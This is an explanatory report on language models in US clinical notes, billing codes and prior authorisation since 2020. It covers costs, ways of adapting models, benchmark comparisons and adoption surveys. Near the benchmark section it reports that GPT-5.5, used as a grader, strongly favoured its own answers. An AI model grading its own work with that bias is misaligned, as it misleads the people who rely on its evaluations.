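# Large language models in clinical documentation, billing and prior authorisation since 2020

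## The paperwork behind a medical visit, as it stood in 2020

Clinical documentation, billing and prior authorisation make up most of the paperwork around medical care. Clinicians keep notes on their patients, hospitals and practices send coded claims to insurers, and insurers require providers to request approval before certain services. Since 2020 all of these parties have begun using large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for some of this work. Products now draft visit notes, suggest billing codes, write and review approval requests, and advise on diagnosis. Documentation and diagnosis raise much the same questions in every country, while billing and prior authorisation mostly concern the United States.

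A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to an input. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a passage, usually a word or part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. The trained model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text so far. Developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses so that it can carry out requests such as "summarise this conversation as a visit note". One model can therefore do many kinds of text work that once needed separate programs. It can also produce a fluent sentence that neither the conversation nor the patient's record supports, an error known as a hallucination.

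Few clinics used anything of the kind in 2020. They did the same work with people, older software and fax machines.

### From the conversation to the payment

Before a woman with private insurance saw her family doctor about back pain in 2020, the practice's staff would check that her insurance was active and how much she would owe. Staff often repeat these checks during a course of treatment. CAQH (2021), a non-profit alliance that surveys US insurers and providers every year about such exchanges, counted about 33 checks per insured person in its data for 2019.

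The patient describes the pain, and the doctor examines her, asks about numbness and past treatment, and decides on physiotherapy and an MRI scan. The doctor enters the order and some of the findings in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, orders, results and messages, but often writes the full note later. Clinicians traditionally jot things down during the visit, then expand and clarify them afterwards, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026). A typical note holds the patient's account, the examination findings, the doctor's assessment and the plan.

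A medical coder, or the doctor, then translates the note into standard codes for the diagnosis and the services. Billing staff put the codes into a claim, a structured request for payment, and send it to the insurer, often through an intermediary company called a clearinghouse. Sometimes the insurer also wants evidence, and the practice sends an attachment such as the note, a laboratory result or an image.

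The insurer checks whether the patient had cover on the day, whether the diagnosis fits the service, and whether the provider had any approval the plan requires. It may pay the claim, refuse it, or downcode it by paying for a lower code than the provider billed. The insurer sends a remittance advice, a statement explaining the payment, with the money, and the patient gets a bill for her share. If the insurer refuses, the practice can correct a clerical mistake and resubmit, or it can appeal by sending a letter and records to argue that the service met the plan's rules. Staff may also have to phone the insurer or log in to its website to learn where a claim stands. People in the business call this whole sequence the revenue cycle.

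Insurers rarely require prior authorisation for an office visit but often do for a scan, so the practice may have to request approval after the doctor orders the MRI and before the appointment. It sends the codes along with the parts of the note that show, for instance, how long the pain has lasted and what the patient has already tried. Reviewers at the insurer compare these with the plan's criteria for medical necessity, which it uses to decide whether a service is appropriate for the patient and should be covered. They may approve the request, deny it or ask for more information, and a contested case can end in a phone call between the doctor and a physician working for the insurer. Providers appeal only a minority of denials, though most appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance for older people. If the scan goes ahead without a required approval,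 the insurer can refuse to pay for it even if there was a sound medical reason.

### Codes, prices and the double use of the note

The diagnosis code comes from the United States' expanded version of ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. In 2020, the code for low back pain was M54.5. The service codes come from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list that the American Medical Association (AMA) owns and updates. The code for an MRI of the lower spine without contrast dye is 72148. CPT codes for office visits also carry an evaluation and management (E/M) level from 1 to 5, which sets the payment for the visit.

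Medicare, the federal insurance programme, uses relative value units to set the payment for each CPT code. Each service has a number of units that reflects the physician's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance, and Medicare multiplies the total by a fixed dollar rate. In 2020 it paid about $76 for a level 3 visit by an established patient (2.11 units) and about $110 for a level 4 visit (3.06 units). Private insurers commonly use the same scale but negotiate their own rates.

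For hospital stays, Medicare and many other insurers pay a set amount according to the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based on the main diagnosis, the procedures and some secondary diagnoses. A patient admitted with pneumonia can fall into a higher-paying group if the record also documents kidney failure.

All of these payments depend on the clinician's note, which serves both as a medical record for the next clinician and as evidence for the bill. Under the 2020 rules for office visits, the level billed usually depended on how much history and examination the note recorded and on the complexity of the doctor's decisions. A doctor who asked about six body systems but wrote down two got credit for two. In January 2021, revised rules removed history and examination from the calculation and based the level on either decision-making or total time, but the note still had to support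 the level billed.

PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute on a workshop with insurers, hospitals and technology companies, describes the result as an incentive to document as completely as possible. A fuller note can raise the payment for a visit even if the doctor did nothing more. That can be fair, since a doctor who writes a hurried note may be underpaid for a difficult case. It can also reward padding, and an insurer that sees only the note will struggle to tell the two apart. Clinicians call one side effect, overlong notes, "note bloat". Berg's *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (2025), from the AMA's news service, gives the example of Sutter Health, a hospital group that tackled the problem by teaching physicians that they could bill by time instead of by the contents of the note. The incentive predates language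 models, but it means that a tool that makes text easier to produce may change prices as well as workloads.

Much of this paperwork also exists outside the United States. Clinicians in many countries type notes into an EHR in the evening, ICD-10 is international, and many health systems pay hospitals through some version of DRGs. Insurers and public health services elsewhere also require approval for some costly treatments. The United States differs in having many insurers with separate rulebooks, and in grading routine visits by what the note documents. According to PHTI, four major US insurers between them require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3 per cent of those codes. Definitions of medical necessity also differ between plans, so one insurer may approve an MRI request at once while another asks for more evidence. PHTI blames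 this variation for a US cost per bill far above that of comparable countries. Traditional Medicare, however, has historically required little prior authorisation.

### The tools of 2020

Doctors used dictation, scribes and templates to write notes. Dictation software turned speech into text word for word, which saved typing but left the doctor to compose the note. A human scribe, in the room or listening remotely, drafted the note for the doctor to check, but this added another wage. Templates filled in standard phrases and tick-boxes, and most EHRs also let doctors copy text forward from earlier visits. Both were fast, but they added a lot of boilerplate and some out-of-date information to the record. Ambient scribes, software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review and sign, were still rare.

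Coders had computer-assisted coding, in which software scans the record for terms and patterns and proposes codes for a person to accept or reject. GAO dates the underlying technology back more than a decade. Providers and insurers also relied on fixed if-then rules written by programmers. A practice's billing software might flag a missing date of birth or a procedure that did not match the diagnosis, and the insurer's software ran its own checks when the claim arrived. Such rules give the same answer every time, and staff can trace why a claim failed. They work on codes and form fields but handle free text poorly.

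CAQH found that in 2019 insurers received 96 per cent of claims through the standard electronic format, but only 21 per cent of prior authorisation requests and 22 per cent of attachments, such as the notes that justified a claim. Another 45 per cent of authorisation requests went through insurers' web portals, where staff typed in the details by hand, and 34 per cent went by phone, fax, post or email. Todd (2019), in *Industry Administrative Transaction Data*, reported a separate survey of insurers in which 70 per cent of attachments came by post and fax for somebody to read, 18 per cent through portals and 12 per cent electronically, mostly in pilot projects. The federal government had not mandated an electronic standard for attachments, and software companies were reluctant to build for one that did not yet exist.

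### Hours and dollars

The best-known measurement of physicians' time is *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky and colleagues, 2016). Observers followed 57 US physicians in four specialties for 430 hours, and 21 of the physicians also kept diaries of their after-hours work. For every hour face to face with patients, the physicians spent nearly two on the EHR and desk work, and then another one to two hours at home each night, according to the AMA's summary, *Allocation of physician time in ambulatory practice*. Insurance and scheduling took up only 1 per cent of their time, according to the health care research firm Advisory Board (2016). Other people did most of the billing work. Physicians with a scribe or dictation support had more time with patients, but they may also have differed from the other physicians in other ways. The sample was small and came from only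 four states.

The CAQH figures for 2019 cover exchanges between providers and insurers in the last year before the pandemic. The costs combine both sides' labour.

| Exchange (2019 data) | Share fully electronic | Cost by phone, fax, post or email | Cost by web portal | Cost fully electronic | Provider minutes saved, manual to electronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance check | 84% | $9.49 | $2.45 | $0.85 | 11 |
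| Prior authorisation | 21% | $13.40 | $7.19 | $3.76 | 12 |
| Claim | 96% | $3.70 | – | $1.27 | 3 |
| Attachment | 22% | $5.76 | – | $1.67 | 8 |
| Claim status inquiry | 72% | $12.85 | $3.33 | $1.14 | 17 |

The *2020 CAQH Index* (Todd and Burnaska, 2021) calculates that a practice would spend 61 more minutes by hand than electronically on a patient whose visit involved all seven exchanges that CAQH timed, the five above plus payment and remittance advice. Most of that time could be saved without artificial intelligence, by using two computers that use the same message format.

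Prior authorisation was the most expensive transaction, taking 20 minutes of a provider's time by hand and sometimes as much as an hour. It made up just 2 per cent of the medical industry's spending on these transactions because it was relatively uncommon. That figure understates the burden, since CAQH counted only the labour of the transaction itself and left out software, follow-up and the time staff spend gathering information. For an authorisation request, gathering information means searching the record for relevant passages and working out which of them meet the insurer's criteria, work that a language model might plausibly take on.

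The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year to measure. CAQH (2022) found that prior authorisation volume fell by 23 per cent as insurers suspended some requirements and hospitals froze elective procedures. The fully electronic share rose to 26 per cent because many staff couldn't reach office fax machines and mail rooms, but 35 per cent still went by phone, fax, post or email. Manual work got slower because staff had to make phone calls about new telemedicine codes and changing rules, and a manual inquiry about a claim took providers 25 minutes on average.

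More recent figures show a slow decline in paper use. In the 2025 CAQH Index, which covers 2024, 98 per cent of claims and 40 per cent of prior authorisations were fully electronic. The share for attachments was 24 per cent, down from 32 per cent a year earlier, after a ransomware attack on the clearinghouse Change Healthcare forced many providers back to manual methods.

Berg reports that physicians worked an average of 57.8 hours a week in 2024, including 27.2 on direct patient care, 13 on indirect care and 7.3 on administrative tasks. The figures come from an AMA survey with nearly 18,000 responses. GAO gives almost the same numbers for US clinicians, a 57-hour week with 7 hours of administration, and has probably drawn on the same survey. The AMA counts prior authorisation, insurance forms and meetings as administrative tasks, but counts writing notes as indirect care, along with orders,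 test results and referrals. A tool that only drafts notes would therefore barely reduce the administrative hours. The survey does not show that the burden has eased since Sinsky's observers did their work, because the AMA asked physicians to estimate their own time, and only in organisations that had chosen to take part. Of these physicians, 22.5 per cent reported spending over eight hours on the EHR outside normal working hours.

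A recent AMA survey, covered in Becker's *Prior auth continues to crush physicians*, found that prior authorisation involves 39 requests per physician per week and takes 13 hours of physician and staff time. That is 20 minutes a request, the same as CAQH's 2019 figure for a manual request, though the match may be a coincidence because the surveys define the work differently. CAQH (2026) still finds that a provider saves 15 minutes by sending a request through the electronic standard instead of by fax, email or post, but 40 per cent of the physicians in the AMA survey have staff who work only on prior authorisation.

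## How language models are fitted to clinical text

Doctors write in a shorthand that is rare elsewhere. The note for the woman with back pain might include this:

> Pt c/o LBP x 6 wks, no numbness. Ibuprofen and PT x 4 wks w/o relief. MRI L-spine ordered.

Domain adaptation is the fitting of a general language model to medical language and tasks. A model trained mostly on books and web pages may misread the abbreviations in clinical notes. "Pt" means patient and "PT" means physiotherapy, although in a laboratory report "PT" is a clotting test. "C/o" stands for "complains of" and "LBP" for "low back pain". To prepare an approval request for a scan, software may have to find in such notes that the pain has lasted six weeks and that two treatments have failed. Developers can train the model further, or leave it unchanged and adapt its input.

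### Models that label text

From 2019 until about 2022, most clinical language models were encoders descended from BERT, which Google released in 2018. During training, BERT learns to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on either side. It then turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the sentence around it, so "PT" gets different numbers in a clinic note and in a laboratory report.

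Adapting such a model took two steps. The first was further pretraining, which repeats the hidden-word exercise on medical text and needs a lot of text but no labels. *BioBERT* (2019) was pretrained for 23 days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), using research abstracts and articles from the PubMed databases. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) continued pretraining both BERT and BioBERT on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, which took 17 or 18 days on a single GPU. They released the resulting model, ClinicalBERT, partly because some institutions lacked even that much computing power.

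The second step was fine-tuning on labelled examples. People mark the relevant phrases in a set of sentences, and further training adjusts the model until it reproduces their marks. For one task, Alsentzer and colleagues used 14,504 sentences with the medical problems, treatments and tests marked. A small final layer gave each word one of seven labels: the start or continuation of a problem, a treatment or a test, or none of these. For the back pain passage, such a model should produce something like the following.

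| Words in the passage | Label |
|---|---|
| LBP | Problem |
| numbness | Problem |
| Ibuprofen | Treatment |
| PT | Treatment |
| MRI L-spine | Test |
| all other words | None |

The best version scored 87.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed phrases and false ones. Ordinary BERT scored 83.5.

A search tool can use these labels, but turning them into a note takes more processing. The model marks "numbness" as a problem although the patient has none, so a second classifier has to detect negation. Another has to link the ibuprofen to the pain, and a programmer has to write rules that assemble the pieces. The network cannot write the note itself because its final layer only assigns one of the seven labels to each word. For the same reason, it cannot add a symptom that nobody mentioned, although it can mislabel the passage.

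Later encoders used more medical text and larger networks. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes PubMedBERT, which was trained from scratch on biomedical text and got substantially better results than models that continued from a general one. The University of Florida trained GatorTron the same way on a larger scale, using text that included more than 82 billion words from its own hospitals and clinics. *A large language model for electronic health records* reports that GatorTron has 8.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 110 million in the largest earlier clinical model. Accuracy improved by 9.6 per cent on judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another and by 9.5 per cent on answering medical questions.

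### Models that write

A generative model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so its answer can contain words that are not in the passage. Given the back pain passage and an instruction to write out the history and plan, it might return: "The patient has had low back pain for six weeks, without numbness. Ibuprofen and four weeks of physiotherapy brought no relief. The plan is an MRI of the lumbar spine." The model has expanded the shorthand and kept the negation, and nobody had to label any sentences first. It might also have written "without numbness or leg weakness", which is plausible, but the passage does not mention weakness. The same prediction process that lets the model write the note can also produce unsupported details like this one, known as hallucinations.

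The Florida group moved to this design in 2023 with GatorTronGPT. *A Study of Generative Large Language Model for Medical Research and Healthcare* (2023) reports that training the largest version, with 20 billion parameters, took about 20 days on 560 GPUs. That is about 11,200 GPU-days, compared with 18 for ClinicalBERT on an older, slower chip. The resulting model could do many jobs. In *Generative Large Language Models Are All-purpose Text Analytics Engines* (2023), GatorTronGPT beat the specialised labelling models on several extraction tasks, but not all.

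Google used a method that needed less computation for Med-PaLM, which started from a general model with 540 billion parameters. The general model scored 67.6 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, more than 17 points above the previous best, according to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), but reviewers found important gaps in its written answers. The researchers left the model's parameters fixed and used a few example answers to train a short string of numbers that goes in front of every question. This improved the answers, but they were still not as good as clinicians' answers.

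Hospitals can now afford to do some fine-tuning themselves. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026) reviews 47 studies of extracting information from text, many of them medical. Fine-tuning every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model takes more than 140 gigabytes of GPU memory. A method called QLoRA stores the model at lower precision and trains only small added layers, so it needs just 12 or 13 gigabytes and a training run takes about a day on one consumer GPU. A general model tuned this way reached an average F1 of 0.897 on finding biomedical terms, ahead of BioBERT and PubMedBERT. General models can do poorly without tuning. On German radiology and pathology reports, those with 12 billion parameters or fewer scored between 0.178 and 0.228, mainly because they missed most of the terms, while encoders reached up to 0.778.

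Labelling models are still useful where the task is narrow and a hospital has its own examples to train on. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, an encoder with 0.1 billion parameters sorted patients' requests better than two generative models about 70 times its size. Only the encoder had trained on that hospital's data, so the test is better evidence for the value of local examples than for the encoder's design.

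### Instructions, retrieval and fixed formats

The simplest way to adapt a finished model is to write better instructions. A prompt can define the task, explain abbreviations, list the permitted labels and show two or three worked examples. Medprompt, a method that combines carefully chosen examples, step-by-step reasoning and repeated runs with the answer options shuffled, matched or beat medically fine-tuned models on standard exam benchmarks, according to the summary in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*. Prompting needs little data and no training, but the user pays for every call. In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), running GPT-5 once over 1,514 notes cost more than $40, or nearly 3 cents a note. That is a trivial expense for one clinic but a large one for an insurer or hospital group with millions of documents. In the same study, some fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better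 on the task and cost much less to run.

Training on medical text does not give a model facts such as which treatments a particular patient tried last month or what her insurance plan requires before an MRI. Retrieval adds those facts to the prompt when a request comes in. The software selects relevant parts of the record by date or type, or it compares the request with stored passages and picks those closest in meaning. For a lumbar MRI, it would fetch the physiotherapy notes and the insurer's current imaging criteria. The hospital needs to index its documents and store the index, and the longer prompts make each call to the model more expensive. Retrieval can also fetch the wrong text, such as last year's policy or an old paragraph that a doctor copied forward. Elvas and Carvalho cite a five-model test in which hallucinations continued even with retrieved text in the prompt.

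Billing and approval software usually needs data in separate fields. Developers can ask for a fixed structure in the prompt, or use software that blocks the model from generating any text that would break the format. For the back pain passage, the fields might be weeks of pain (6), treatments tried (ibuprofen, physiotherapy), numbness (no) and weakness (not stated). Without a "not stated" option, the model would have to guess yes or no when the passage doesn't mention a symptom. A format check will catch a missing field but not a wrong value.

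Elvas and Carvalho combined several of these methods in an experiment with 20 Portuguese hospital reports. They gave four general-purpose models a list of eight kinds of information to extract, definitions in clinical Portuguese, two worked examples and a strict output format. All the models ran on a laptop without a separate GPU, and no reports were sent to the cloud.

### Why access to patient text decides the method

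The methods differ most in how much patient text they need and which patients it comes from. Further pretraining takes millions of notes, which few organisations have. GatorTron could use 290 million notes from about 50 million patient encounters because the University of Florida's health system already held them, according to *UF-HOBI at "Discharge Me!"* (2024). Researchers elsewhere mostly relied on MIMIC-III, which is a narrow sample of medicine. Its adult records cover 38,597 patients admitted to intensive care at a single hospital between 2001 and 2012, according to *Hurtful Words* (2020).

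In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA allows a hospital to share notes freely once it has de-identified them, either by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by getting an expert's opinion that the risk of recognising anyone is very small. Removing identifiers is laborious because names and dates appear throughout free text, and it changes the language of the notes. In MIMIC-III, markers replace the names. ClinicalBERT did no better than ordinary BERT at finding the names and other identifiers that de-identification must remove, and Alsentzer and colleagues attributed this to the markers.

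Researchers have tried to work around the shortage. *Federated pretraining and fine tuning of BERT using clinical notes* (2020) tested a method in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own notes and shares only the changes to the model. The Florida group used GatorTronGPT to write 20 billion words of synthetic clinical text, then trained another model on it. Meanwhile, developers trained general models on growing amounts of public text. *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* puts the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 at over 15 trillion word-pieces, roughly a hundred times GatorTron's 90 billion words.

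Prompting and retrieval avoid much of the difficulty of assembling clinical notes for training, because they use one patient's text at a time, for that patient's care or bill. HIPAA permits a hospital to send that text to an outside company that has signed a business associate agreement, a contract to protect it. The contract does not necessarily let the company train on the notes. A hospital can therefore start using a strong general model long before it could assemble a training set. A hospital that wants to keep notes on its own machines has to run a model locally. That model is usually smaller, and medical training matters more for smaller models.

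### Medical training against a strong general model

The fairest test of medical training compares a model before and after it. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and scored each by how often it beat the others. On tasks with checkable answers, Google's general 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, scored 0.461, and its medical version, MedGemma, scored 0.502. The 4-billion-parameter versions scored 0.321 and 0.378. These gains were modest, and much larger general models scored highest, including Gemini 3 Pro at 0.663. Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model with 235 billion parameters, scored slightly below its general counterpart on the checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but well above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

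Some of this gain may reflect better style rather than more medical knowledge. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight general models on up to 9.5 billion word-pieces of German medical text and tested them at 18 points during training. An AI judge's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90 per cent of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion word-pieces, while scores on factual questions took 3.5 billion. With so few models, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but other measures showed the same pattern: clarity and helpfulness levelled off early while factual accuracy kept rising. On a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models finished above their starting point.

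Medical training can also make a model worse at some tasks. In *MeditronFO* (2026), it clearly raised exam-style scores for three of six models and left the other three about the same, but four of the six lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on a test of following instructions. For a tool that has to fill in an insurer's form exactly, that loss outweighs the gain. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically tuned 8-billion-parameter model understood medical jargon worse than the general model it came from. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) had already reported that adding medical skill to a finished general model tended to reduce its general ability.

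*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google added medical images to MedGemma's pretraining but no further medical text, because the general training mixture was already so large. Google trained the text-only version on a larger model's answers to medical questions, about 200,000 of which were synthetic, and it lost little general ability.

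Comparisons between a small medical model and a large general one are harder to interpret because the models differ in size and age as well as training. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 per cent, far ahead of every medical model, but MedGemma (5.9 per cent) came close to Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.4 per cent). *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that such results do not show medical tuning to be ineffective. On these results, though, a buyer who can use the largest general models has little reason to prefer a small medical one on accuracy alone.

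In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a study in which general models beat two specialised reference tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that three AI models graded answers to 500 benchmark questions and 12 physicians graded answers to 100 real questions. It also reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, partly because the benchmark questions may have been in the general models' training data, and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stood by the study.

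A second comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It tested OpenEvidence and three general models with web search switched on, using 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A group of 149 US physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The table gives each system's share of comparisons won minus its share lost, in percentage points, for physicians who saw the answers without citations.

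| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also led on 187 questions from an independent benchmark, by a smaller margin of 14.1 points on accuracy. There are reasons to discount the results. The other questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its pairings. OpenEvidence still led among physicians who had no account with it, but by less.

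Feng and colleagues also had the three general models grade the same answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a weak negative correlation with the physicians' (−0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1). This weakens the evidence from the AI-graded part of the NYU study and from the open-ended scores in most of the benchmarks above, which also rely on AI graders.

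Neither study isolates the effect of medical training. OpenEvidence combines a model with a medical literature search and a layout made for clinicians, and Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to this kind of engineering and customisation. They gave the general models little more than the question. A hospital might close the gap with similar engineering, by adding its own records, policies and instructions to a general model.

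Spichak reports that the chatbots many hospitals are introducing for physicians run on general-purpose models, sold with assurances of HIPAA compliance, and describes OpenEvidence as a model trained on medical literature. Companies disclose little else about these models. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because it had no version number. Sellergren and colleagues say one reason to run an open model such as MedGemma is that a hospital can freeze and document it, and so know that the model it tested is still the one in use.

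## Who uses the tools, and how use has grown since 2020

Most hospitals that use language-model tools buy them instead of building them. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals. Of the hospitals using generative AI, which here mostly means language models, 85 per cent had a tool from an outside developer and 61 per cent had one from their EHR company. Only 29 per cent had developed one themselves, and many of those had probably adapted a commercial model.

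### From visit notes to claims

Companies were working on ambient scribes before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Nuance, known for its Dragon dictation software, launched Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX) in 2020. In 2023 Nuance, by then part of Microsoft, added OpenAI's GPT-4 to the product. Nuance's chief technology officer, cited in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025), believes generative AI got such products ready for the market sooner.

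Large roll-outs began in October 2023, when the Permanente Medical Group, which employs Kaiser Permanente's doctors in Northern California, offered scribes to thousands of its physicians. Over 14 months, more than 7,000 of them used scribes for more than 2.5 million patient encounters, which *Beyond human ears* cites as a sign of how fast the tools spread. That averages only about 25 encounters per physician a month, so many of them must have started late or used the scribe only occasionally. More health systems followed in 2024, including six in the United States that deployed Abridge, a competitor of DAX, between February and October (*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*). About 60 ambient scribes were in use by March 2025, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems*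 (2025). The institute knew of no other health technology that had spread so fast without a legal mandate.

With so many similar products on sale, companies added other functions. By early 2025 some offered nursing notes, referrals and orders, and many were starting to suggest billing codes for office visits. Abridge expanded into hospital claims in September 2026 with a "pre-bill review" tool. Hospitals already employ documentation specialists to check that the record supports the codes, and these staff may have to question a doctor weeks after the patient has gone home. According to *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI* (Pennic, 2026), the tool compares the coded diagnoses and DRG with the record and the recorded bedside conversations before the hospital sends the claim. It flags any mismatch and links to the evidence. It also flags whether a complication was present on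 admission, because hospitals can face penalties for conditions that patients acquire during a stay. The tool does not change codes, and staff decide whether to hold, adjust or release the claim.

Abridge has contracts with more than 300 US health systems and expects to support over 100 million conversations in 2026. A recording that a doctor makes to save typing may also serve as evidence for the bill.

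### Hospitals, clinicians and visits

Estimates of how many people use these tools range from under 10 per cent to 100 per cent, mainly because the surveys count different things. The 100 per cent figure comes from Poon and colleagues, who surveyed 43 non-profit US health systems in autumn 2024. All of them reported some activity on ambient notes, but 17 were only developing or piloting a tool, 20 had deployed one in limited areas and 6 had deployed one fully. More of the systems (10) had fully deployed AI for medical coding. Small organisations were underrepresented, as only one respondent had annual revenue below $1 billion, compared with about a quarter of all US health systems.

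The 2025 hospital survey is broader, and Richwine and colleagues weighted its results to represent the whole country. It found that 73 per cent of hospitals used ambient documentation, 45 per cent used AI to suggest billing codes from the chart and 30 per cent used it to generate prior authorisation requests. One person answered for each hospital, and a hospital piloting an ambient scribe in a single clinic would count the same as one using it in every examination room.

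Richwine and colleagues also report that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32 per cent in 2024 to 77 per cent in 2025. This overstates the growth, because the 2024 figure covers only tools integrated with the EHR, while the 2025 figure also includes separate ones. The share using integrated tools nearly doubled, to 61 per cent. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) found that 62.6 per cent of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic, the leading EHR, had ambient scribes. This is below the national figure of 73 per cent, even though hospitals with Epic tend to adopt AI more than others. The study may have used older data or a stricter definition.

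The share of physicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 13 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2024 and 28 per cent in 2026. The 2023 figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*. The later two, which GAO also quotes, come from the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which did not cover other clinicians.

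This is an imprecise count of scribe users because the survey item combines billing codes, medical charts and visit notes, so it includes doctors who use AI to find a code but write their notes alone. "Progress notes" come under a different item, along with discharge instructions and care plans, which 30 per cent of physicians selected. A doctor with a scribe could reasonably tick either box or both. The survey's headline figure of 81 per cent covers any use of AI in the practice, including summaries of medical research, the most common use. It also includes the 9 per cent of physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Without them, 72 per cent used at least one tool, up from 48 per cent in 2024.

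The share of hospitals with a scribe (73 per cent) can exceed the share of physicians who use AI for notes or codes (28 per cent) because only about a quarter of the physicians in the survey worked in hospitals, and a hospital may buy a scribe for a few departments or have many doctors who ignore it. The Peterson Health Technology Institute found three groups of clinicians in the health systems it consulted: heavy users, people who used the scribe for some visits, and people who rarely used it or had stopped.

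Measures of use can differ widely within one organisation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 166 of the 329 clinicians in a network of emergency departments used an ambient AI scribe between May 2024 and June 2025, but that the scribe produced fewer than 9 per cent of the network's notes. A survey of hospitals would count this network as a user, and a survey of its clinicians would put use at about half. The study also reports that 16 per cent of patient encounters had an AI note, which is hard to reconcile with its count of notes, but both figures are far below the share of clinicians who used the scribe.

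Use varies even among volunteers. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a summer 2025 pilot in which nurse practitioners and physician assistants used the scribe in 67 per cent of 8,100 visits. One clinician used it in 30 per cent of visits and another in 89 per cent. Colleagues outside the pilot handled another 32,983 visits, so the scribe was used in about 13 per cent of all visits. These differences matter for judging the tools because some benefits grow with the share of visits in which a clinician uses the scribe, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's roll-out.

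### Billing departments and insurers

In a 2023 survey, 46 per cent of US hospitals and health systems said they used AI in the revenue cycle. AKASA, a company that sells AI for billing, commissioned the survey of more than 450 hospital finance leaders. The American Hospital Association's *3 Ways AI Can Improve Revenue-Cycle Management* (2024) repeats the figure and adds that 74 per cent had some form of automation, including software that repeats fixed steps. The 46 per cent figure does not show how many hospitals used language models, since "AI" in billing can also mean older prediction software.

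A follow-up survey in April 2025 asked 519 finance leaders about generative AI specifically. Fierce Healthcare's *Adoption of AI for hospital RCM surges* (2025) reports that 80 per cent were "exploring, piloting or implementing" it, but about half of those were only exploring. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, cites the older figure of 46 per cent in *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* to argue that AI is pushing up hospital bills.

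Surveys of insurers give even higher figures. NAIC (2025), the association of state insurance regulators, reports that 84 per cent of the 93 health insurers surveyed by 16 US states from November 2024 to January 2025 said they were using AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives 92 per cent, which includes insurers that were only planning or considering using AI. Both figures count ordinary statistical models such as regressions, which are much older than language models.

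Of the ten areas of business in the state survey, prior authorisation had the lowest share of AI in production, at 29 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for fraud detection and 62 per cent for deciding claims. For individual health plans, 52 insurers listed AI for approving authorisation requests and 9 listed it for denying them. Those counts probably include planned and experimental uses, because 52 insurers would be well over half of those selling individual cover.

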